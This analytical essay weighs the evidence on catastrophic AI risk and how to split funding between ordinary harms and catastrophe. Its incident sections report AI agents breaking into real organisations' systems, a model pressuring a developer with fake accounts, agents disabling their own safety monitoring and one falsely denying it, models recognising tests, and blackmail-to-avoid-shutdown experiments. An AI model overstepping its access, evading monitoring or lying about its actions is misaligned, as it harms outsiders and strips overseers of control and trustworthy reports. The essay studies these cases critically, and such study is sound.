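No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe, so researchers can't study one the way Hoffmann studied wrongful arrests and have to infer the danger from other evidence. A real event, such as an AI agent breaking into a company's servers, proves that such conduct can happen, though usually on a much smaller scale than in the scenarios people fear. A laboratory test measures what a particular model does, or can do, under conditions the testers chose. Forecasts and surveys show what informed people expect and why, but those people may be wrong.

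### Agents that attacked real systems

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The best known is the attack on Hugging Face, which involved hundreds of agents, according to Benton's *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026).

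In June an OpenAI agent also breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government didn't learn of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". For about three months, any count of incidents based on the public record would have missed this breach.

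Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission. All four happened during hacking tests that the same outside partner had built. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given the models a real connection.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI deliberately gave the model internet access because a real attacker would have it. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the task in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. It used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious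 code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

These cases settle an old argument by showing that AI systems do sometimes go beyond what anyone asked of them and act against outsiders. Models from more than one company have done so. The cases support the claim, from the standard argument for misalignment, that goals are hard to specify, and they fit that argument's claim that more access is useful for almost any goal. None of them involved an AI rapidly improving itself or fighting off people trying to shut it down.

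The published cases closest to an AI resisting correction involve monitoring. On 20 October, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). One of the agents then falsely denied doing so.

### How far the incidents can be scaled up

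The Medicare breach did little damage, but it is unclear how reassuring that is. A competent human hacker can also get into one portal. To cause a catastrophe, an agent would have to keep going for weeks, probably across many organisations, while security teams noticed and fought back. The incidents don't show whether an AI could do that, because none of them tested it and nobody knows how much further these agents would have gone with a different task.

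The rate in AISI's test is just as hard to apply to everyday uses, such as asking a chatbot to tidy a spreadsheet, because the test conditions were very different. Mythos 5 had a hacking task, an open internet connection and none of the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models. The rate was 21% (9 of 43 runs), with a 95% Wilson interval of about 11% to 35%, but that range applies only to more runs of the same test.

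After finding its four incidents, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for more. An automated first pass picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. To calculate a failure rate, it would be better to divide four by the number of runs in which a model could have broken into a real system and had some reason to. The full 481 million is a poor denominator because most of those transcripts probably came from settings where the model could not reach an outside system.

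The larger scan is still fairly good evidence that the Anthropic logs it covered don't contain dozens of similar break-ins. But an earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts missed one of the four incidents because it overlooked a set of runs with internet access. The larger scan also relied on Claude to judge Claude's conduct, so the result would be more convincing if people read a sample of the transcripts.

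### Did the agents mean to do it?

Anthropic told Congress in a letter that its incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later backed away from this claim, and Amodei has conceded that the company could have handled the letter better (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*).

The letter had a point, because a model told to hack into a simulated company, with no reason to doubt that the company is simulated, is doing its job. The faulty connection explains why the attack reached a real target, but not why a model would continue after seeing signs that the target was real, so the transcripts matter more than the network settings.

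Misconfiguration is a weaker excuse in the AISI case, because the institute had deliberately enabled internet access and a real developer was clearly not part of a simulated network. The model might still have treated everything it encountered as part of the exercise. If so, it had no hostile aim, but the effect on the developer was the same.

OpenAI has said its monitoring cases could be a "benign" kind of over-persistence, in which an agent tries too hard to finish a job, though it also said it had no satisfying explanation. Over-persistence explains the false denial less easily. The agent could have been trying to hide something, or it could have made up an answer about its own past actions, as chatbots often do about other things.

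Testing what changes an AI's behaviour is more useful than arguing about what it "really" wanted, which may never be settled. Researchers could rerun the same task with a plain statement that the outside systems are real and off limits, then with closer monitoring, then with an easier legitimate way to finish. If clear limits are enough to stop the agent, better instructions can reduce the problem. It would be much worse if the agent stopped only when someone appeared to be watching.

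### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in its models "very low". It raised the rating to "low" in August because of the cybersecurity incidents, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the August rating with eight claims. Three of them are that the models probably have no strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from milder misalignment. This is a sensible way to build a safety case, because if one claim is wrong, the others can make up for it. It works less well if one weakness, such as a model behaving better in tests than in real use, affects several claims at once.

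In October, METR reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers thought the risk of catastrophe as of July was probably low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would guess.

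This review was fairly light, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the risk report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but it redacted nothing, and METR says its conclusions did not change during Anthropic's review. The veto seems to have done little harm here, since METR published such an unflattering verdict, but readers can't know about reviews that a company has blocked.

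The reason for the "low" verdict matters because a model's inability to do much damage is no longer a reason to consider it safe once it, or its successor, gains that ability. The evidence that models can't do much damage is already getting weaker. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities because it lacked hard enough tasks. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. By August, Anthropic's staff were making heavy use of a more capable model, known only as Model 2.

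In November METR reviewed a different part of the same risk report, on AI that speeds up AI research, this time with extensive access to non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but adds that those models may plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. SiliconANGLE describes the threshold as progress at twice the pace it had before AI began to help. Because it is unclear whether the models crossed the threshold, Anthropic needs a better way to measure this.

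Discovering an earlier incident can also weaken a review that relied on a lack of incidents. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, partly because people had used the model for weeks without any major incident. An early version of that model had broken into a real system in January, but Anthropic didn't discover this until August. The break-in happened during a test, so what METR said about public use was still true, but it was less reassuring than it must have seemed at the time.

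### When a model suspects a test

In December 2026 AISI reported that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) treats this as part of a wider problem. Companies often have one AI model read another's actions and written reasoning to stop the second model before it does harm, and several of the properties that make this possible are weakening.

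Finding no misconduct in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour if the model can recognise the test, because it may behave well only when it suspects one. Suppose testers run 1,000 trials and see no misconduct. By the rule of three, the true rate is probably below 0.3%. But if the model suspects a test in 960 of those trials and always behaves well when it does, only the other 40 show how it behaves when it suspects nothing. With 40 trials, the upper limit on the rate of misconduct in that situation is 7.5%.

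That reading is pessimistic, because a model can consider that something might be a test without believing it, and can believe it without behaving differently. A careful employee might wonder whether a strange email is a security drill and handle it correctly either way. Testers would also need to know how often the model suspects a test in real use. If it does so 96% of the time there as well, its suspicion can't explain a difference between its behaviour in tests and in real use. GPT-5.2, however, labelled only about 5% of real conversations as tests, compared with nearly all the conversations in some traditional tests.

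Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, and newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum reports that the two disagree about whether better training or awareness of being evaluated explains the improvement. If awareness explains it, the improvement may not carry over to use outside the laboratory. Comparing runs in which the newer models' output mentioned a suspected test with runs in which it didn't would help, but can't settle the question, because a model may detect a test without mentioning it.

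A bad result can also be misleading if the agent suspects the scenario isn't real, because it may do things in a game that it wouldn't do to a real person. Anthropic relied on roughly this idea in its letter to Congress.

### Reading intention into staged behaviour

Some researchers think the field reads too much into its alarming results. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on AI "scheming" (secretly pursuing misaligned goals) with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe famously signed "water" and then "bird" when she saw a swan. She might have invented a name for it or just been pointing out some water and a bird. Summerfield and colleagues, some of whom worked at AISI, argue that researchers in both fields attribute human traits too readily, rely on anecdotes, and lack a clear theory of what they are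 looking for.

The criticism applies well to experiments in which a model threatens blackmail to avoid shutdown. The researchers write the scenario, including the compromising secret and the engineer who has it. The model was trained on many stories and may be continuing this one in the obvious way. A single transcript doesn't establish a motive, so it would help to run the same scenario without a planned shutdown. If the model sends the threat just as often, self-preservation isn't the reason.

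The criticism that tests are staged has less force against the incidents of 2026, because nobody scripted the agents' attacks on Hugging Face or the Australian government. Staging also matters less for some dangers than for others. An agent that takes control of a hospital's computers endangers the hospital even if it is only playing a part. Motive becomes important for predicting what the agent will do next, and claims about scheming often have the least evidence for such predictions, which need the most.

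### Why a harmful answer doesn't measure uplift

Misuse risk depends on uplift, or how much the AI adds to what a user could do without it. A dangerous answer from a chatbot doesn't establish uplift, because the same information may be in a library, the user may be unable to follow it, or a beginner may not notice that a step is wrong. A chatbot that never writes anything forbidden could still provide uplift by answering many innocent-looking questions.

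Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, complain that red-team exercises stop as soon as harmful content appears and rarely check what a motivated person could do with ordinary web search. They define uplift as a ratio:

uplift = performance of people with AI ÷ performance of people without AI

A ratio of 1 means the AI adds nothing, and a ratio of 5 means that people do five times as well with it. The recommended experiment for measuring this ratio has at least three conditions: people using search engines and other common tools but no AI, people using those tools and AI, and the AI doing the task alone. The third condition shows whether the human contributed anything. If the AI does just as well by itself, even a user with no relevant skill might succeed by copying its output.

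Such trials are easy to get wrong. Suppose 2 of 50 people succeed at a task without AI, and 5 of another 50 succeed with it. The uplift ratio is 2.5, but a gap at least this large would turn up about 44% of the time even if the AI made no difference. The trial can't establish uplift or rule it out. Vaccaro and colleagues find that existing studies, including several by AI companies, often have too few participants or no proper control condition. They want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would matter for safety, because missing a real danger is worse than a false alarm.

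When nobody succeeds without AI, the ratio becomes infinite because its denominator is zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that AI has given people a new ability. It is a reasonable basis for running a second trial, but one lucky participant with AI could produce the same result.

The ratio also leaves out how many people are trying. If 1,000 people a year attempt a catastrophic attack and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, about one attack succeeds per century. A tenfold uplift raises that to one per decade. If only ten people a year try, the same uplift raises the rate from one success every 10,000 years to one every 1,000 years. Experiments on volunteers can't show how many attackers there are, so that number has to come from police and intelligence work.

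Researchers also can't ethically ask volunteers to make a pathogen, so they have to use a harmless task that needs similar skills. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest accepting a substitute only if results on it predict results on similar tasks reasonably well, for example with a model that explains more than 25% of the variation. A model just above that threshold would leave almost three quarters of the variation unexplained, so the substitute could still be a poor guide to performance on the real task.

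The disagreement about uplift is sharpest in biology. RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* found that three models from 2024 gave accurate guidance on a laboratory task relevant to making viruses, and concluded that AI could already guide motivated users towards biological weapons. AI companies disagree with that kind of inference. According to Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*, when biosecurity experts shared worrying chatbot transcripts with the New York Times, the companies replied that such answers weren't enough to let someone cause real harm.

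Amodei seems more worried. In a reply that Mowshowitz reprints, he explained Anthropic's strict biological safeguards by saying that "we've seen concerning results in bio uplift trials" and that the company had blocked what might have been real attempts at misuse. His account deserves some weight, because strict safeguards annoy paying customers. But outsiders can't judge how concerning the results were without knowing the size of the trials, the tasks and the comparison group's results.

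### The GAO's test of four chatbots

In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, secretly tested Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reports that all four produced information that could help someone plan and carry out an attack. Two produced plans for mass-casualty bombings, and the other two for attacks on the power grid. Each plan took less than 12 hours. Every chatbot's safeguards reacted at some point, but the investigators got past them each time.

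The test was better than most red-team exercises in two ways. The investigators used the products that the public uses, and they used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check whether the plans would work. Many evaluators of harmful answers can't tell whether a plan is workable.

According to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026), the companies objected that the GAO had no control group to show whether a search engine would have provided the same material, and said they had since strengthened their safeguards. They are right about the control group, and without one the test did not measure uplift. A second team with the same deadline and only a search engine would have made a useful comparison. But the test did show that the safeguards failed to prevent answers they were supposed to block. One chatbot locked the investigators'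 account only after it had given them the information.

Success with all four chatbots is also weak evidence of how often an ordinary criminal would succeed. GAO investigators are patient professionals, and someone with less skill might have given up after the first refusal. The test is even weaker evidence about pandemics. A bomb in a city could kill many people, but that scenario is very different from a small group making a new disease, and uplift for one task doesn't transfer to the other.

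### What AI experts believe

Expert estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe, known in slang as "P(doom)", range from effectively zero (AI researcher Yann LeCun) to 99% (computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade falls between the two. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with training or professional experience in AI to find out why these estimates differ so much.

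| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% |
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks | 43% |
| Artificial general intelligence is too far away to worry about | 42% |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% |

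The first and third rows add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the respondents must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, since someone can think that people exaggerate the danger of plane crashes and still want engineers to worry about them.

Field found that the answers formed two clusters. Respondents who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that it would have no goals, that people could switch it off, and that others overstated the risks, while those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected it to resist. Whether people could switch AI off seems central to the disagreement. Agreement that they could averaged 3.4 out of 5 among respondents who wanted artificial general intelligence soon and 1.8 among those who never wanted it.

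The least worried respondents also knew least about AI safety. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that many different goals share useful sub-goals. Field concludes from this that better explanations should be the first step. He may be right, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it, so the survey can't show whether the knowledge or the worry came first. The most worried respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, and a sceptic could equally use that to explain their worry.

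The percentages aren't very reliable. Field emailed 1,090 people and about 10% answered, and those who did may care more about the subject than those who didn't. Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship programme that Field belonged to. The answers also predate the incidents of 2026 and much of AI's recent progress in mathematics. The survey defined artificial general intelligence as AI that does science and mathematics research better than the best human scientists, and the share who think that is too far away to worry about has probably fallen from 42%.

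Even a perfect survey would only measure opinion about something that has never happened. The reasons behind the estimates are more useful than the numbers, because some of the reasons can be tested. For example, an agent that interferes with its own monitoring is evidence against the view that people can always turn it off, though not decisive evidence, since OpenAI did find out about the interference.

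### Comparing the two bodies of evidence

| | Ordinary failures | Catastrophic scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Companies can estimate it from real conversations | Nobody has a catastrophe to count, only smaller incidents |
| Severity | Known from deaths, injuries and lost benefits | Inferred from smaller events, tests and theory |
| Repeatability | Testers can ask the same questions again | Testers can repeat a test of an agent, but not a catastrophe |
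| A negative result | Puts an upper limit on the failure rate for similar questions | May mean that the model was too weak or recognised the test |

The frequency of ordinary failures is easier to estimate than that of catastrophes, partly because companies have access to the relevant data. OpenAI can replay a million conversations to estimate how often a chatbot gives bad advice, even if outsiders can't. No company has private data on how often AI takes over the internet. A company can count a model's attempts to get around limits, but it currently can't measure how many of those attempts would lead to something worse.

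The evidence on severity is much stronger for ordinary failures. Arkansas cut the care hours of people who needed them, and investigators could work out who was affected. The worst outcome in a catastrophic scenario comes from an argument about what a capable system could do. That argument may be sound, and some parts of it now have evidence behind them. However, the Medicare breach was minor, and it is almost no guide to how severe an attack by a much more capable agent would be.

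Tests of dangerous agents are harder to repeat than tests of, say, a chatbot's advice about a baby's fever, which testers can rerun under exactly the same conditions. AISI could give a new model the task that went wrong with Mythos 5, but it has since tightened its controls on internet access, as AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains. That was the right decision, but it means a lower rate of misconduct in the next round could be due to the new controls, the new model or both.

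People are most likely to go wrong when they interpret negative results. ChatGPT came out four years ago, and no AI catastrophe has followed. If the chance of one had been 50% every year, there would still have been a 1 in 16 chance of getting through four years without one. So the record can't rule out even a level of risk that almost nobody believes in, and most of it comes from models much weaker than today's. Human extinction could also never appear in the record, because no one would be left to record it. The absence of a catastrophe so far is therefore very weak evidence that AI is safe, and an equally poor reason to think that one is due.

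## Dividing attention and money between the two

Suppose ordinary AI failures kill 10,000 people a year. The figure is invented, since nobody has a worldwide count. A catastrophe that killed all 8 billion people alive would cause the same loss on average if its yearly chance were:

10,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 0.00000125, or 1.25 in a million

This compares expected losses, meaning the number of deaths multiplied by their probability. By this measure, anyone who puts the yearly chance of extinction above 1.25 in a million, as some sceptics do, should consider it the larger risk. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which a sceptical group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.1% and a worried group put it at 25%. Spread evenly over 75 years, even the sceptics' figure comes to about 107,000 expected deaths a year.

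The comparison leaves out lesser catastrophes. One that killed 80 million people would match the 10,000 deaths if its yearly chance were 1 in 8,000. The comparison also leaves out harms other than death, such as the hours of home care that disabled patients in Arkansas lost. Someone could count lost care as a fraction of a death, but choosing the fraction would be a moral judgement.

### The difference a programme makes

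A funder choosing between two programmes should compare what each would change for the same money, not just the size of the risk each addresses. Old age kills far more people than house fires, but smoke alarms are still a good buy.

If one programme saves 100 lives, another does as much good in expectation by lowering the chance of extinction by:

100 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 1 in 80 million

Nobody can measure so small a change. By the rule of three, it would take about 240 million years without a catastrophe to show that the yearly chance is below 1 in 80 million. Past deaths caused by AI don't help much either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that extrapolating from them would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but that the estimate would apply only to current technology. The gap between Lohn's two groups is about 20 million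 times larger than the change the funder wants to detect.

In practice, estimating the chance that a new test would prevent a catastrophe means multiplying guesses. Perhaps there is a 1 in 10,000 chance this year that an AI agent with a particular flaw would go on to kill everyone, a 1 in 100 chance that the test would find the flaw, and a 1 in 80 chance that the company would then fix it and would not have found it otherwise. Multiplied together, these give a 1 in 80 million chance. If each guess is five times too high, the result is 125 times too high.

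A programme could also make things worse. The UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 to learn how dangerous it was, and the model used the test's internet connection to target real people. A funder who can't tell whether a project lowers the risk by 1 in 80 million or raises it by the same amount has no reason to prefer it to saving 100 lives.

Lohn suggests asking experts how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen and, separately, how strong the evidence is that it won't. One expert who says "25%" may have good evidence on both sides, while another who gives the same figure may have almost none on either. The two cases call for different spending. If the second expert is right that nobody knows much, research that produces evidence is worth more than a large programme based on the 25%.

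### Should tiny probabilities decide anything?

Many people distrust this sort of calculation because it can justify almost anything. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) describes the standard example, Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger threatens an astronomical punishment unless the victim hands over some money. The victim thinks the threat is almost certainly empty, but the punishment is so large that paying has the higher expected value.

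Some arguments about existential risk do look like this. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) quotes Bostrom's estimate that the future could hold the equivalent of 10⁵² human lives. Bostrom calculates that even if this estimate has only a 1% chance of being right, lowering existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth vastly more than a billion lives. The paper proposes a different decision rule for such cases. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* makes the more practical objection that people are very bad at reasoning about a chance of 1 in a sextillion, and that at that scale they would have to consider countless other bizarre possibilities.

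Defenders of work on AI catastrophe usually reply that the probabilities they have in mind aren't tiny. Hubinger's estimate was above 10%. This is a good answer to someone who thinks the danger is negligible, but it doesn't answer the objection about the programme. The funder's 1 in 80 million is the chance that the programme makes the difference, which could be that small even if the chance of catastrophe were above 10%.

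Lewis (2023) gives a better reply in "Most*, small probabilities aren't pascalian". People routinely act on risks of around one in a million, and most of us think that is sensible. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, yet pilots rehearse for engine failure throughout their careers. Lewis wouldn't dismiss a risk of one in a million or higher as Pascalian, and he considers that threshold conservative.

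The 1 in 80 million is well below that threshold. But Lewis also shows that people can make any sensible precaution look pointless by dividing it into small enough parts. By his rough estimate, failing to look before crossing a road once adds about 8 in a million to the chance of injury. That might seem small enough to ignore, but never looking would be reckless. Similarly, 80 programmes that each lower the chance of extinction by 1 in 80 million would together lower it by one in a million. So a small contribution can be worth making if the whole effort has a decent chance of working. The argument about AI safety should be about whether it has that chance, which a high estimate of doom doesn't establish.

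### How much evidence a severe risk needs

The philosopher Huw Price, who co-wrote the earlier criticism of Nature's editorial, thinks the editorial left out a basic rule of safety. As Price (2024) puts it in *Big bang, low bar*, the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one is much worse. Courts do the reverse and let some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones.

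Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the rocket seals fail, and managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the chance at about 1 in 100. Price concludes that people who want to set aside a warning about extinction carry the heavier burden of proof. He answers the objection that no one has solid probabilities for AI by saying that risk managers often have to work with experts' rough judgements, because doing nothing is also a choice.

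Price is right that the risk deserves study, but his rule is less useful for dividing a budget. It identifies dangers too serious to ignore, which could justify funding anything from one researcher to a thousand. He takes commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk from species-threatening AI. It is unclear what would count as a "flight" for AI. If each year counted as one, the limit would allow 800 expected deaths a year. If each model release counted as one, the risk allowed each year would depend on how many models companies released.

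In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Jones (2025) estimates what reducing this risk is worth. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they evaluate safety rules. By that measure, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than the US produces per person in a year. Jones concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases he models, even without counting future generations. The recommended amount in his baseline case is 15.8% of GDP.

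That baseline looks far too high given the paper's own assumptions, at least in the March 2025 version. Jones assumes a 1% risk over ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Ten years at 15.8% would cost about $134,000 per person and lower the risk by a third of a percentage point. Jones values a life ten years from now at $7.5 million, so that reduction is worth only about $25,000 per person. The model appears to compare the benefit of ten years of spending with the cost of one year's lost consumption. On the baseline assumptions, even the first dollar would return only about 31 cents.

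This isn't a strong argument against spending, because the assumption about effectiveness is a guess. The first million dollars of testing might easily do ten times as much good per dollar as Jones assumes, and so return about $3 for every dollar. Jones finds that spending isn't worthwhile when the risk is low and the available measures don't work well. Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes, without appealing to the far future. That approach is sound, but it would be more persuasive with evidence about what particular programmes achieve.

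### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the calculation altogether. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, and that people can keep control of it without drastic measures. They think a useful probability needs either a record of similar events, as car insurers have, or a precise model, as poker players have, and that forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither. Their earlier essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, makes this case at greater length.

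Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, by which they mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could help to find out. The asteroid YR4 was a similar case. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. It was always either going to hit or miss, and further observation settled which. If research could do the same for catastrophic misalignment, it should be high on a funder's list.

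Instead of relying on probabilities, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage from shocks nobody has predicted. They would put most defences outside the model. A chatbot that writes a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketer from a scammer, but an email filter can block the scam. A company that sells genetic material can screen orders whether or not the customer used AI. These defences would work against a misaligned AI as well as a human attacker.

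Their reassurance about misalignment has held up less well. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible. If it stole them, they argue, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave it more power. This assumes that an AI can do serious damage only after deployment. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face and the Claude models that broke into other organisations' systems were in internal testing, which was supposed to catch such behaviour.

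Resilience still seems the best starting point for a funder who doesn't know whom to believe, but it requires some guesses about probability. To choose between better email filters and better pandemic defences, the funder needs some idea of which shock is more likely, even without writing down a number.

### Urgent harms first

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) makes the most direct case for putting present harms first. It argues that money and researchers' time are limited, that current harms are urgent, and that the systems that could threaten humanity seemed remote in July 2025. Progress appeared to be slowing, and in a survey of 475 AI researchers, 76% doubted that scaling up current methods would produce general intelligence. The commentary found "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary technician.

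That last claim is badly out of date. By November 2026, METR thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed a threshold for speeding up AI research. The Brookings commentary also says that protective measures will become necessary as AI approaches general intelligence, so by its own reasoning the order of priorities should have changed.

The argument about urgency doesn't depend on slow progress. A person who gets dangerous medical advice tonight can't wait for a ten-year research programme. But distant dangers can be urgent too. If it takes eight years to learn how to control a very capable system, and such a system may arrive in five, the research is already late. A funder needs to know how long each remedy takes as well as when the harm arrives.

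### Can present harms build up to a catastrophe?

If ordinary harms could add up to a catastrophe, money spent on preventing them would also help prevent catastrophe. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse.

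Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Deepfakes have made it nearly impossible to agree on facts, automation has eliminated almost 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and surveillance has eroded trust in governments. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and distrustful governments fail to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

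One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, so a local crisis can quickly become global, as Covid-19 did. That explains how a collapse could spread, but not why it would be permanent, and economies recovered from Covid-19. In the scenario, much of the damage comes from a huge cyberattack, which would be a catastrophe even in a healthy society. The earlier harms mainly make it harder to recover.

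Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, argue more modestly that AI could make a catastrophe more likely or a good response harder, even if it doesn't cause the destruction itself. For example, if social media algorithms spread false claims about vaccines, a future pandemic could kill more people. In their map of such links, tension between states, which an AI arms race could worsen, affects five of the six sources of existential risk they consider. AI surveillance affects only one, the chance of a lasting repressive regime. They call conclusions from the map "speculative at best", since it doesn't show how strong any link is.

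This is a good reason to look at each present harm separately. Fixing a chatbot's advice about a baby's fever would save lives but do almost nothing to prevent a war. Protecting officials from convincing fake intelligence might do both. Suppose a programme saves 100 lives and also lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 800 million. The second effect adds 10 expected lives saved, which is worth having but wouldn't justify a programme that was otherwise poor value.

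Kasirzadeh wants researchers to give equal attention to sudden and gradual routes to catastrophe. Kasirzadeh makes a good case for giving the gradual route some attention, but showing that it exists doesn't show that it is as likely as the sudden one. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that gradual harms such as inequality and the erosion of democracy are very serious, but doubt they would end humanity. Both views support monitoring by many bodies that share what they find, so that a bank regulator and an election agency could notice that the same AI system is causing trouble in both banking and elections.

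### Human failings and checkpoints

Two popular arguments suggest that a funder could protect humanity without spending much on superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the first, which they call the argument from human frailty, roughly like this:

1. AI threatens humanity's existence only in combination with human failings, such as haste, ignorance or malice.
2. Reducing those failings would therefore reduce the threat.
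3. People have good reasons to reduce them anyway.
4. So there is little need to spend much on scenarios involving superintelligence or an AI takeover.

The first three steps look stronger after 2026. A configuration mistake gave Anthropic's models the internet connection they used to break into other organisations, and a routine check could have caught the mistake. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, a forum post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), collects more examples. At OpenAI, a bug once reversed a model's reward signal, so training made its answers as sexually explicit as possible. The team was asleep and found out only when training had finished. At Meta, a director of alignment had to run to her computer to stop an AI agent from deleting her emails.

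But the conclusion doesn't follow. The UK institute connected Mythos 5 to the internet on purpose. Someone had to think about how a capable agent might treat outsiders to see that this was a mistake, and under this argument, studying that kind of scenario isn't worth much money. Swoboda and colleagues raise a similar objection. They also point out that if every possible disaster counts as a human failing, the argument's first step becomes trivial, because it doesn't help anyone decide which failings to fix.

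The second argument is that people will have several chances to prevent an AI from destroying them. They could decline to build a superintelligence. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer was "don't build one". If they built a superintelligence anyway, they could keep control of its electricity and chips, keep it away from weapons, or switch it off.

Swoboda and colleagues consider the later checkpoints nearly useless. A superintelligence could copy itself to many places, hack into weapons systems and persuade people to help it, so cutting the power might come too late. This is plausible but close to true by definition, because they define a superintelligence as far better than humans at almost everything. The argument applies much less to an AI only somewhat more capable than people. The off switch could work against such a system if somebody noticed the problem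 and had permission to use it. The forum post's worry is that nobody would, because companies and governments often ignore early warnings.

The best time to intervene is before a dangerous system exists, but that requires people to recognise the danger and cooperate. No leading company joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023. Several executives endorsed a slower pace in September 2026, which is more promising, although a slowdown is easier to endorse than to carry out. Dangers are also getting harder to recognise as models learn to tell when they are being tested.

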